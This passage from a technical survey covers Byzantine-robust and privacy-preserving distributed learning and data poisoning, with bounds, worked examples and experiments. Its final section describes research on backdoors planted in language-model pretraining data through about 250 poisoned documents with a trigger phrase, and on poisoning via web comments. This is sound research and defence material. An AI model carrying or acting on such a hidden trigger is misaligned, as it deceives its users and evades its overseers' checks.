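*Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo, 2021) proposed a compromise called SHARE. As in bucketing, the server divides the workers into random groups of m and applies a robust rule to the group averages. SHARE computes each average with secure aggregation, which masks the individual updates.

As in bucketing, one Byzantine worker can corrupt its whole group's average, so in the worst case the number of Byzantine workers the rule tolerates falls by a factor of m, the group size. With 60 workers, the median tolerates 29 Byzantine workers if the server sees every update, 9 if it sees only the averages of groups of three, and 2 if it sees only the averages of groups of ten.

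Velicheti and colleagues tested SHARE on CIFAR-10 with 60 workers, 12 of which trained on false labels. Krum and the trimmed mean worked well with groups of three but lost accuracy as the groups grew. Twelve attackers exceed the worst-case limit of 9 for a median, but false labels are a mild attack, and a group's honest members dilute their effect. Zeno++, which scores each group's average on data held by the server, matched training without attackers at every group size. For this scoring, the researchers gave the server 5% of the workers' training data, which members of a real federation may refuse to share.

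An honest update is lost if it shares a group with a Byzantine one and the rule rejects the group's average. SHARE can therefore regroup the same updates several times per round and average the results, but this weakens privacy. Suppose four workers form pairs three times, with worker 1 joining a different worker each time. Worker 1's three pair sums add up to the total of all four updates plus twice its own. The server can get that total by adding the two pair sums from any one grouping, so it can calculate worker 1's update.

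Velicheti and colleagues acknowledge this risk, yet their experiments use ten groupings by default. With 60 workers in groups of three, ten groupings give the server 200 averages of 60 unknown updates, which is normally enough to calculate every update. A single grouping is safer, and they found it often gave good results. It also requires little communication, because each worker uploads its update once and agrees on masks only with its own group.

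Workers can also break the privacy of a small group by colluding with the server. In a group of three, two colluding members can subtract their own updates and expose the third member's. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also combines group averages with robust rules, and it assumes that the server never colludes with workers.

### Finding a median by counting

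An average over only a few workers reveals a lot about those workers. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which workers find an approximate median without showing anyone an update or a small-group average. They repeatedly count how many of them hold a value at or below some threshold.

The earlier example has ten gradients, with eight honest values between −0.34 and −0.06 and two very high false ones. The search starts with the range from −1 to 1, and a majority is six workers.

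| Threshold | Workers at or below it | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −1 to 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 to 0 |
| −0.25 | 2 | −0.25 to 0 |
| −0.125 | 6 | −0.25 to −0.125 |
| −0.1875 | 5 | −0.1875 to −0.125 |

Further counts would narrow the range to −0.16, the upper of the two middle values.

Each worker makes the comparison on its own machine and answers 1 or 0. It splits the answer into shares for a small, randomly chosen committee of workers. The committee checks that the answer is 1 or 0 without learning which, and adds it to the other workers' answers. Higher committees combine the totals, and the last one adds random noise before revealing the count. A Byzantine worker can change a count by at most 1, however extreme its update.

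The median alone would tolerate almost half the workers being Byzantine, but the committees need a larger honest majority, so Giskard tolerates fewer than a quarter. For one parameter, ten counts and 10% Byzantine workers, Touat and colleagues estimate that the busiest worker would send and receive 392 GB in a network of 1,000 workers and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so even a tiny neural network would generate far more than phones could handle. Giskard's load per worker is still up to 722 times smaller than in designs where one committee does everything.

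Using a median also reduces accuracy when the workers' data differ. Touat and colleagues simulated 100 workers, 25 of them Byzantine, on handwritten digits. On a very uneven split (α = 0.1), Giskard's median reached 18% accuracy under one attack, while a more elaborate rule called CAF reached 97%. On a milder split (α = 1), the figures were 96% and 99%. CAF's calculations are impractical on secret shares.

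A defence can also compute on encrypted updates. Touat and colleagues describe Sable, in which a single powerful server calculates a trimmed mean of the encrypted updates, provided that the server follows the protocol.

| Method | What others learn | Cost | Byzantine workers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of visible updates | Every update | One upload per worker | Fewer than 1/2 |
| Secure aggregation with the mean | The total | Less than twice the communication | None |
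| SHARE with the median | Averages of m workers | One masked upload per grouping | Fewer than 1/(2m) |
| Giskard | Noisy counts and the median | 392 GB per parameter and round for the busiest of 1,000 workers | Fewer than 1/4 |

### Noise gives attackers cover

A trained model can reveal its training data even if nobody saw the updates. Differential privacy limits this by adding enough random noise that changing one record makes no outcome more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and user-level privacy extends the same guarantee to all the data one worker holds.

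If each worker adds the noise itself, honest gradients spread out. In the ±1 example, changing one of a worker's 100 numbers from +1 to −1 moves its mean by 0.02. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every gradient then gives an ε of about 1 and a δ of 1 in 100,000 over 100 rounds. Honest gradients that were typically within 0.1 of the correct value now spread about ten times as far, so two Byzantine workers who always send high values can shift the median of ten by about 0.3. Training then settles near θ = −0.1 instead of 0.2. User-level privacy would need 100 times as much noise, because replacing a worker's whole share can move its mean by 2.

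Worker momentum averages out some of this noise, but training for longer doesn't solve the problem. For the same privacy guarantee, a run of 10,000 rounds needs ten times as much noise per round as a run of 100. Averaging over the longer run reduces the noise by a factor of 100 instead of 10, so an error of about 0.1 remains in both cases.

Adding the noise after aggregation is better, because the robust rule can then compare clean updates. Touat and colleagues tested this on handwritten characters with 11,850 workers, 24% of them Byzantine. Under the most damaging attack, with ε = 100, Giskard, which adds noise after aggregation, reached 63.1% accuracy. When workers added the noise themselves, CAF reached 16.0% and the median 10%. An ε of 100 gives almost no formal privacy guarantee, but Giskard also did better at ε = 10. Against attackers who reversed their updates, it reached about 91%,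 about 56 points higher than either alternative. These tests simulated the two ways of adding noise without running the cryptography.

### Limits on privacy, robustness and accuracy together

Better algorithms can't remove all of this error. In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023), Allouah and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error when the algorithm must protect single records and also tolerate Byzantine workers. As in the proofs of the limits for unlike data, they considered two possible sets of honest workers that the algorithm can't tell apart. They then turned the distributed algorithm into one that runs on a single machine, where a limit on private learning was already known.

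Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, extended the theory to user-level privacy and workers with different data. They assume that the workers trust the server with their updates, so the noise protects them only from other workers and from outsiders who study the model. For any such algorithm with d parameters, there are losses for which the expected squared gradient of the final model is at least of the order of

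(f/n)·G² + (1 + f/n)·d·G²·log(1/δ) / (ε²(n − f)²)

where G is again the part of the heterogeneity that doesn't shrink as the average gradient does. The first term is the familiar cost of Byzantine workers with unlike data, and the second is the cost of privacy.

With 1,000 workers, 10% of them Byzantine, a model with 10,000 parameters, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/100,000, the first term is 0.1·G² and the second is about 0.63·G², ignoring constants. With 10,000 workers and the same proportion of attackers, the second term falls to about 0.006·G² while the first doesn't change. User-level privacy is therefore much more practical for a large phone application than for a federation of ten hospitals.

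More data per worker doesn't help in this worst case, because a worker's examples may all be copies of one example. Both terms depend on G² because when workers have the same data, none of them has distinctive information to protect, and an attacker among them is easier to detect.

A trusted server matters a great deal when there are attackers. Xiang and colleagues compare the upper limits on error guaranteed for their algorithm, ByzULDP, which uses a trusted server, and for CafCor, which doesn't trust the server and has workers add noise that partly cancels between them. With 100 Byzantine workers among 1,000, the main privacy term in the limit is 1.1 times its value without attackers for ByzULDP and 101 times for CafCor. The gap between the actual errors could be smaller.

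ByzULDP matches the order of the lower bound for strongly convex losses, but a gap remains for non-convex ones. It uses a trimmed mean, and the choice of aggregation rule affects how much noise the server has to add. Suppose 51 workers hold +1 and 50 hold −1. If one worker switches from +1 to −1, the median moves from +1 to −1, while a trimmed mean that discards ten values from each end moves by only 2/81. Hiding one worker's data would therefore take about 80 times as much noise with the median as with the trimmed mean.

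Experiments by Xiang and colleagues fit this. They trained image classifiers with 1,000 workers, 250 of them Byzantine, and gave each worker only two classes. With user-level privacy, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping reached useful accuracy within ByzULDP, and the trimmed mean did best. Giskard avoids the median's sensitivity by adding noise to counts, each of which one worker can change by at most 1. But each count weakens the privacy guarantee, so maintaining it requires noise that grows with the square root of the number of counts. A model with four times as many parameters needs twice as much noise in each count.

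### When the server already holds the data

There is no reason to hide updates from a server that already has the examples they were computed from. A data-centre operator therefore doesn't need masks, small groups or committees. It can apply any robust rule to individual gradients, and it can check a gradient by recomputing it instead of relying on an audit under secret sharing.

An operator who wants to publish a model that reveals little about the people in the data still needs the noise of differential privacy, but the server can add it once, after aggregation. The workers then send exact gradients, so those from honest workers stay close together and copies of the same computation still match.

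In a data centre, the harm that privacy noise does to training also no longer depends on the number of machines. Xiang and colleagues' bound protects each worker's data as a unit, but in a data centre the unit to protect is a record or a person, and one person's records may be spread over many workers. If an operator uses ten machines to train on the data of a million people, the noise has to hide one person among the million.

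Masking the updates doesn't help an operator that rents strangers' machines either, because those machines see the training examples anyway. If the data is public, the updates and the finished model reveal nothing private.

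## Poisoned examples concentrated in a few workers or spread over all

Recomputing a worker's gradient reveals whether the worker calculated it correctly, but not whether the data was poisoned. The harm depends partly on whether the attacker poisoned the data before or after the operator divided it among the workers.

Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of a central dataset, and the operator then divides it randomly among workers, 1,000 examples to each. Each worker receives about ten poisoned examples. The probability that a given worker receives none is about 0.99^1000, or 0.00004, so every worker in a cluster of 100 almost certainly has some. Robust aggregation relies on a majority of workers having clean data, which this cluster almost certainly lacks. If the attacker instead controls the data of 1% of the clients in a federation, the other 99% stay clean and provide the majority that robust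 aggregation requires.

In the ±1 example, if an attacker turns 100 of the −1s into +1s before the deal, training settles near 0.4 instead of 0.2, whether the server uses the mean or the median. Repeating the computations only reproduces the poisoned gradients. If the attacker instead waits until after the deal and fills one worker's share with +1s, the other nine shares still average about 0.2, so training settles at 0.28 with the mean and about 0.21 with the median.

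### One bound for both kinds of poison

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, analysed the two cases together. An attacker can rewrite all the data of f workers out of n, and up to b of the m examples that each remaining worker holds. The server doesn't know which workers or examples these are. It tries to minimise the average loss over the genuine examples of the remaining workers. The smallest excess loss that any algorithm can guarantee is of the order of

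(f/n) · ζ²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ

Here ζ² bounds the heterogeneity between honest workers, and σ² bounds the gradient noise within one worker's genuine data. The constant μ measures the curvature of the loss through the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, |∇L|² ≥ 2μ(L − L*), where L* is the lowest possible loss. Under this condition, the gradient can't be small unless the loss is close to its minimum. Strongly convex losses satisfy it, and so do some non-convex ones.

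The first term is the familiar one for Byzantine workers when data differ across workers. The second comes from the same kind of argument, applied to examples instead of workers. Suppose a worker holds 90 zeros and ten ones, and up to ten of these numbers may be false. The correct mean is 0 if the ones are false and 1/9 if ten of the zeros are false. The worker can't distinguish these cases, and the other workers can't help if they all hold the same 100 numbers, as they do in the proof.

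An algorithm that trims twice achieves this order of error. Each worker computes a separate gradient for every one of its examples, discards the b highest and b lowest values for each parameter, and sends the mean of the rest. The server then takes an ordinary trimmed mean of the workers' results. The first trimming takes a lot of computation, because a worker with 1,000 examples has to compare 1,000 full gradients in every round, while ordinary training needs only their sum.

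Randomly assigning examples to workers reduces ζ² to about S²/m, where S² is the total variance of single-example gradients, but leaves σ² close to S². If a fraction δ of the data is poisoned, the resulting error is therefore about δS²/(mμ) when the poisoned examples are concentrated in a few workers and about δS²/μ when they are spread over all of them. With m = 1,000 examples per worker, spreading them makes the error 1,000 times as large.

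The next table applies the formula, without the proof's constants, to the ±1 numbers on ten workers. A tenth of the data is false in each case, and μ is 1.

| | Random split | Split by value |
|---|---|---|
| One worker holds only false data | 0.0009 | 0.096 |
| Every worker holds 10% false data | 0.095 | 0 |

The zero arises because a worker with 90 genuine values of −1 and ten false values of +1 discards the ten highest, leaving only −1s. Because S² = ζ² + σ², the entries in each column add up to 0.096. Changing the split therefore shifts vulnerability from one kind of poison to the other without reducing the total.

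Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that when workers hold different data, a few fully poisoned workers do more harm than the same amount of poison spread over all workers. By their formula, this holds when ζ² exceeds σ², ignoring constants. With Dirichlet splits of the ±1 numbers, concentrated and spread poison do equal harm at α = 1, and concentrated poison does about ten times as much harm at α = 0.1.

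The bound covers only attacks meant to raise the average loss. Farhadkhani and colleagues leave targeted attacks, which make a model fail on particular inputs, to future work.

### How close poisoned data comes to Byzantine power

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, for losses that meet their conditions, weaker defences can't guarantee a lower order of error than defences against Byzantine workers, even if attackers can only poison data. When the f corrupt workers compute correctly on false data, no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)·ζ²/μ. Worker momentum followed by a trimmed mean guarantees an error of that order even if the same workers send arbitrary values.

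The two threats also slow training in a similar way. The number of rounds the server needs to come within ε of the unavoidable error includes a noise term proportional to (1 + f)/n. Nine corrupt workers among 100 make this term ten times as large as it would be with none. It grows because a few honest workers may draw a rare, extreme example during the run, and the server can't tell them from workers with invented data. The guarantee against Byzantine workers also multiplies this term by the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to μ. Farhadkhani and colleagues suspect this factor is unavoidable but haven't proved it.

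The 2022 equivalence theorem by Farhadkhani and colleagues is a stronger claim about a narrower setting. It applies only to personalised federated learning with convex losses and a constant learning rate. It concerns where the shared model ends up, not how fast it gets there. It guarantees only that a suitable poisoned dataset exists, and that dataset could be huge, though a small one was enough in their experiments.

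Differences between users' data make every algorithm more vulnerable to false gradients, so the theorem implies that they also make every algorithm in this setting more vulnerable to false data. Farhadkhani and colleagues found a simple protection, which is to change the penalty that ties each user's model to the shared one. If the penalty is the squared distance between the models, a user's pull on the shared model grows without limit as the user's model moves away from it, but if it is the plain distance, the pull never exceeds a fixed strength. This is also how a mean differs from a geometric median.

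The theorem does not cover neural networks, which Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested experimentally in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. Earlier poisoning attacks had only slightly reduced a network's accuracy, while false gradients could make it useless. But researchers had usually let the sender of false gradients adapt in every round, while the poisoner had to choose all the examples in advance. Bouaziz and colleagues gave both the same opportunities. Their poisoner knew the current parameters and could add new images at every step, chosen so that their true gradients resembled a harmful one.

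This attacker could reduce an image classifier's accuracy to chance level by poisoning as little as 1% of the data. Poisoning was still less effective overall than sending false gradients directly. One reason is that a small colour image contains only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so no image could produce most false gradients.

How much this result matters depends on who holds the data. A federated worker receives the parameters in every round and can change its data between rounds, so it has most of what the attack requires. Someone who plants false examples in a data-centre operator's dataset usually has to do so before training begins and never sees the parameters. The operator can prevent later additions by fixing the dataset in advance, but a service that trains continuously on its users' activity can't do this.

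Equal training error also doesn't imply equal harm on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) compares Byzantine workers with data poisoning by generalisation error, the gap between a model's loss on its training data and on new examples. For some data distributions, Byzantine workers can make this gap grow strictly faster than the worst possible poisoning can. This is compatible with the 2024 bound, which concerns only how well the algorithm minimises the loss on the honest workers' examples.

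### When the plain mean does better

Some attackers can change only labels. For example, a user who wants to weaken a spam filter can mark spam as genuine but can't rewrite the gradient that the mail program computes. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) recommend the plain mean against such attacks if honest workers hold very different data.

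The argument compares two distances. Let ξ be the largest distance between any honest worker's gradient and the honest average, and let A be the largest distance between any poisoned worker's gradient and that same average. A Byzantine worker can make A arbitrarily large, but false labels can't do so in softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, because the size of the inputs limits the gradient whatever the labels are. When each honest worker holds a single class, A and ξ are of the same order. A poisoned worker's gradient is then about as unusual as an honest worker's, so there is no particular reason to expect a rule that removes unusual gradients to remove the poisoned ones.

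Peng and colleagues proved bounds on the squared gradient that remains after long training. The table gives these bounds as multiples of ξ², without constants, for the case where A and ξ are of the same order. The FABA rule repeatedly discards the gradient furthest from the mean, and δ is the fraction of poisoned workers.

| Rule | Limit | With 10% poisoned | With 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
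| Mean | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.10 | 0.30 |

These are upper limits, so a robust rule may do better than its entry. For the mean, however, Peng and colleagues also proved that no algorithm that treats all workers alike can do better than order δ². This agrees with the (f/n)·ζ² in Farhadkhani and colleagues' bound, because in the worst case behind that bound, a fraction δ of the honest workers is far from the rest. The average squared distance ζ² is then only about δ times the largest, ξ².

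In the split by value, suppose one of the four workers with −1s relabels them all as +1. The honest workers are then six with +1 and three with −1, so the correct θ is 1/3. The mean comes closest, at 0.4. A trimmed mean that removes one value from each end gives 0.5, and the median gives 1. Under a random split, if one worker reverses the sign of all its numbers, the median is typically more accurate than the mean, with an error of about 0.02 instead of 0.04.

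The experiments trained classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs on ten workers, one of which had false labels. When each worker held one class, the mean was the most accurate rule for every type of model, though the attack still reduced its accuracy. The trimmed mean failed on the neural networks. When the data was divided at random, most rules were nearly as accurate as training without an attack, and on the simplest model the mean was clearly the worst. On a moderately uneven split (α = 1), the best rules varied with the model and dataset. LFighter, a defence designed for false labels, clusters the gradients and discards the small, dense clusters. It was among the best on the moderate split but lost its advantage when each worker held one class.

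The mean is therefore reasonable only if workers cannot send arbitrary gradients. A single worker that edits its training software instead of its labels can move the mean to any value.

Another argument for the mean is that real attackers may control very few clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) studied poisoning in federated systems like those that companies run. According to Peng and colleagues, it found the mean robust when fewer than 0.1% of the workers were poisoned, but gave no theory to explain this. With a million phones, 0.1% is 1,000 poisoned phones, and a round that draws 1,000 phones at random includes one poisoned phone on average.

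This reasoning doesn't apply to a federation of ten hospitals, where one compromised member is 10% of the clients. It is also less reassuring for services where anyone can easily open accounts, because an attacker doesn't need to break into existing users' phones. The 0.1% figure reflects how hard it is to compromise clients, so an operator relying on it needs a reason to think its own clients are equally hard to compromise or imitate.

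### Finding the false examples

An operator that holds the data can search it for poisoned examples. It can read samples, remove duplicates, ask a second person to check doubtful labels, and discard sources it doesn't trust. If it records where each example came from, it can also respond to an attack it discovers late by deleting everything from the same source as the poisoned examples and retraining from parameters saved before the model was trained on any of that data.

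A federated server can't do any of this because it receives only updates. It can exclude a client, which also removes that client's genuine examples, or it can ask clients to filter their own data. Asking may help if an outsider has planted text on an honest user's phone, but not if the client is the attacker. With secure aggregation, the server can't tell which client's update changed the total.

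In their equivalence paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that training should use only signed data, which provably comes from a known source. Signatures prevent an attacker from adding examples in other people's names, but they don't stop users from submitting false data. When there is no agreed right answer, such as which posts count as abuse, a user can always claim that unusual data reflects an honest opinion. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that rejecting such data may then mean ignoring a minority.

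Filtering has weaknesses too. Bouaziz and colleagues note that defences against poisoned data tend to rely on strong assumptions, such as a clean reference dataset or a convex loss, and that attackers have found ways around these defences. They recommend combining several imperfect ones.

### Training separate models and letting them vote

A data holder can also limit what a poisoned example can affect without finding it. In Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the operator divides the dataset into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part, and predicts by majority vote among the classifiers.

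Suppose 50 models are each trained on a separate part of the data, and for one picture 35 vote "cat", 14 vote "dog" and one votes "fox". An attacker who corrupts one part controls at most one vote. Changing a vote from "cat" to "dog" narrows the gap by two, so with ten corrupted parts "cat" still wins by at least 25 to 24. With eleven, "dog" could win by 25 to 24. The guarantee holds however many false examples each corrupted part contains and however cleverly the attacker chose them.

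The guarantee for each prediction depends on how clear the vote was. A picture with 26 votes for "cat" and 24 for "dog" has almost no protection.

Levine and Feizi's method assigns each example to a part by a hash of its content, so adding or deleting one example affects only one part. If the operator instead put the first 1,000 examples in the first part, the next 1,000 in the second and so on, an attacker who inserted one example near the beginning would shift examples across every later boundary and might change all the models. Altering an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, which may affect two parts, so a guarantee against ten insertions or deletions covers only five altered examples.

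*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data. If the 50 models, when trained on clean data, classify a picture with the trigger correctly by a wide margin, a few poisoned examples can't reverse the vote.

Averaging gradients spreads the influence of one worker's poisoned example to every other worker. When the example changes the average, the server sends the resulting parameters to all the workers, which compute their next gradients from them. After one round, the example has influenced every part of the model. Partition-and-vote keeps the influence inside one of the 50 models because the models never exchange parameters.

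However, each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data, and the operator must run all 50 to make one prediction. The defense also protects against only small amounts of poison. With 50 parts of 1,000 examples each, ten false examples are 0.02% of the dataset. If 1% of the dataset is false, each part contains about ten poisoned examples and the guarantee no longer holds, as with the workers at the start of this section. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that voting relies on the assumption that poisoned examples are few compared with the whole dataset.

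*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that no defence can beat partition-and-vote by more than a constant factor. With a dataset of N examples, partition-and-vote can tolerate on the order of N/s poisoned ones, where s is the number of clean examples the most data-efficient learner needs to classify an input correctly. A learner that needs 100 examples instead of 1,000 would allow ten times as many parts and tolerate about ten times as much poison.

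The later paper *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models, chosen by a fixed pattern. Levine and Feizi also proposed a version for attackers who can change only labels. In that version, each model learns from all the inputs without their labels and from the labels in its own part, so dividing the data harms it less.

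A federation's data is already divided among its members, so in principle each member could train a separate model and the models could vote. If 1% of the members were poisoned, 99% of the votes would be clean. But a model trained on one phone's data would be poor, and it couldn't vote for a class missing from that data. Differences between members' data would therefore narrow many of the vote margins on which the guarantee depends.

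### Poisoned documents in language-model training

Developers train language models on text from the public web, which anyone can add to, so poisoned examples enter the dataset before the operator distributes it to its machines. Researchers used to describe such attacks by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controls. This made larger models look safer, because they train on more text, and 0.1% of a huge dataset is more than most attackers could write.

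Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half of the models received the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The rest, which all came from the two smallest sizes, received half or double that. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase.

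The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 was enough to indicate noticeably damaged text. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

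Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. This time they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen so far. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success of a fixed number of poisoned ones.

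When many poisoned examples shared a batch, the model needed to see more of them in total for the attack to work. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If so, shuffling doesn't hinder the attacker, since it spreads the examples over many steps. They expect the effect of sharing a batch to be unimportant in realistic attacks, where poisoned examples would rarely be grouped this way.

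These backdoors are hard to detect from the workers' gradients. Suppose the 13-billion-parameter model trains on four million tokens per step, divided among 64 workers. The run takes 65,000 steps, and only about one in 260 includes a poisoned document. In such a step, a clean majority of 63 workers remains, but the document makes up less than 3% of the other worker's batch, and its effect on the gradient is probably small compared with the ordinary differences between batches.

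The bound with b/m doesn't contradict this finding, because it concerns the average loss. Poisoning 0.00016% of the data hardly changes the average loss, which suits an attacker who wants a backdoor to stay hidden.

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. They also tested only simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more poisoned examples.

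In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined the steps before and after pre-training. They simulated adding misleading text to public comment sections and followed it through the collection and filtering of web pages. Of the pages in a large web crawl, 3.4% had comments. The comments survived plain-text extraction in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters. About 0.13% of all pages could therefore carry such text into a training set, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of one recent collection.

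The filters removed most of the false text, although they weren't designed to detect it. They select whole pages by features such as language and writing quality, and pages with ordinary comments passed only slightly more often than pages with false text, at 7.2%. Text placed in advertisements never reached the training data because the crawler's plain text didn't include it. Some developers also use a model to rewrite their training documents. Rewriting removed unnatural trigger strings but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims written in ordinary prose.

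Graf and colleagues then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on small amounts of text that favoured one company over a competitor, and the models came to prefer that company. After instruction tuning on clean data, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The drop is encouraging for larger models, but the test measured a shift in preference. A backdoor may last longer if clean data never triggers it.

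General damage to a model follows a different rule from backdoors. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared poisoned language models with matching clean ones and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase was roughly C·ε^a, where ε is the fraction of poisoned tokens. Both C and a changed with model size and during training.

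The exponent surprised them because it wasn't a whole number. In a smooth problem, poisoning a small fraction ε of the data moves the best parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of that movement, so the exponent a should be 2. The ±1 data behave this way. Changing 10% of the data from −1 to +1 moves θ by 0.2 and raises the loss by 0.02, while changing 5% moves θ by 0.1 and raises the loss by 0.005.

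Halder and colleagues show that the exponent can differ from 2 when rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples reduces the poison's influence but also loses some of this information. In a simplified regression model, the exponent for the best compromise depends on how common extreme examples are and on the amount of data relative to the number of parameters. For one level of extremes (q = 3 in their notation), the exponent is 0.6 when data and parameters grow in proportion and 1.33 when data is plentiful. Halving the poison then reduces the damage by about 34% or 60% respectively, compared with 75% in a smooth problem. It is still a hypothesis that the same mechanism operates in real language models.

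An operator's filter therefore has to meet a different standard for each threat. Removing 90% of the poison reduces general damage by a predictable factor, whatever the size of the dataset. Whether a backdoor works depends on how many poisoned documents are left. If an attacker plants 2,000, the same filter leaves about 200, between the 100 that failed and the 250 that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments.
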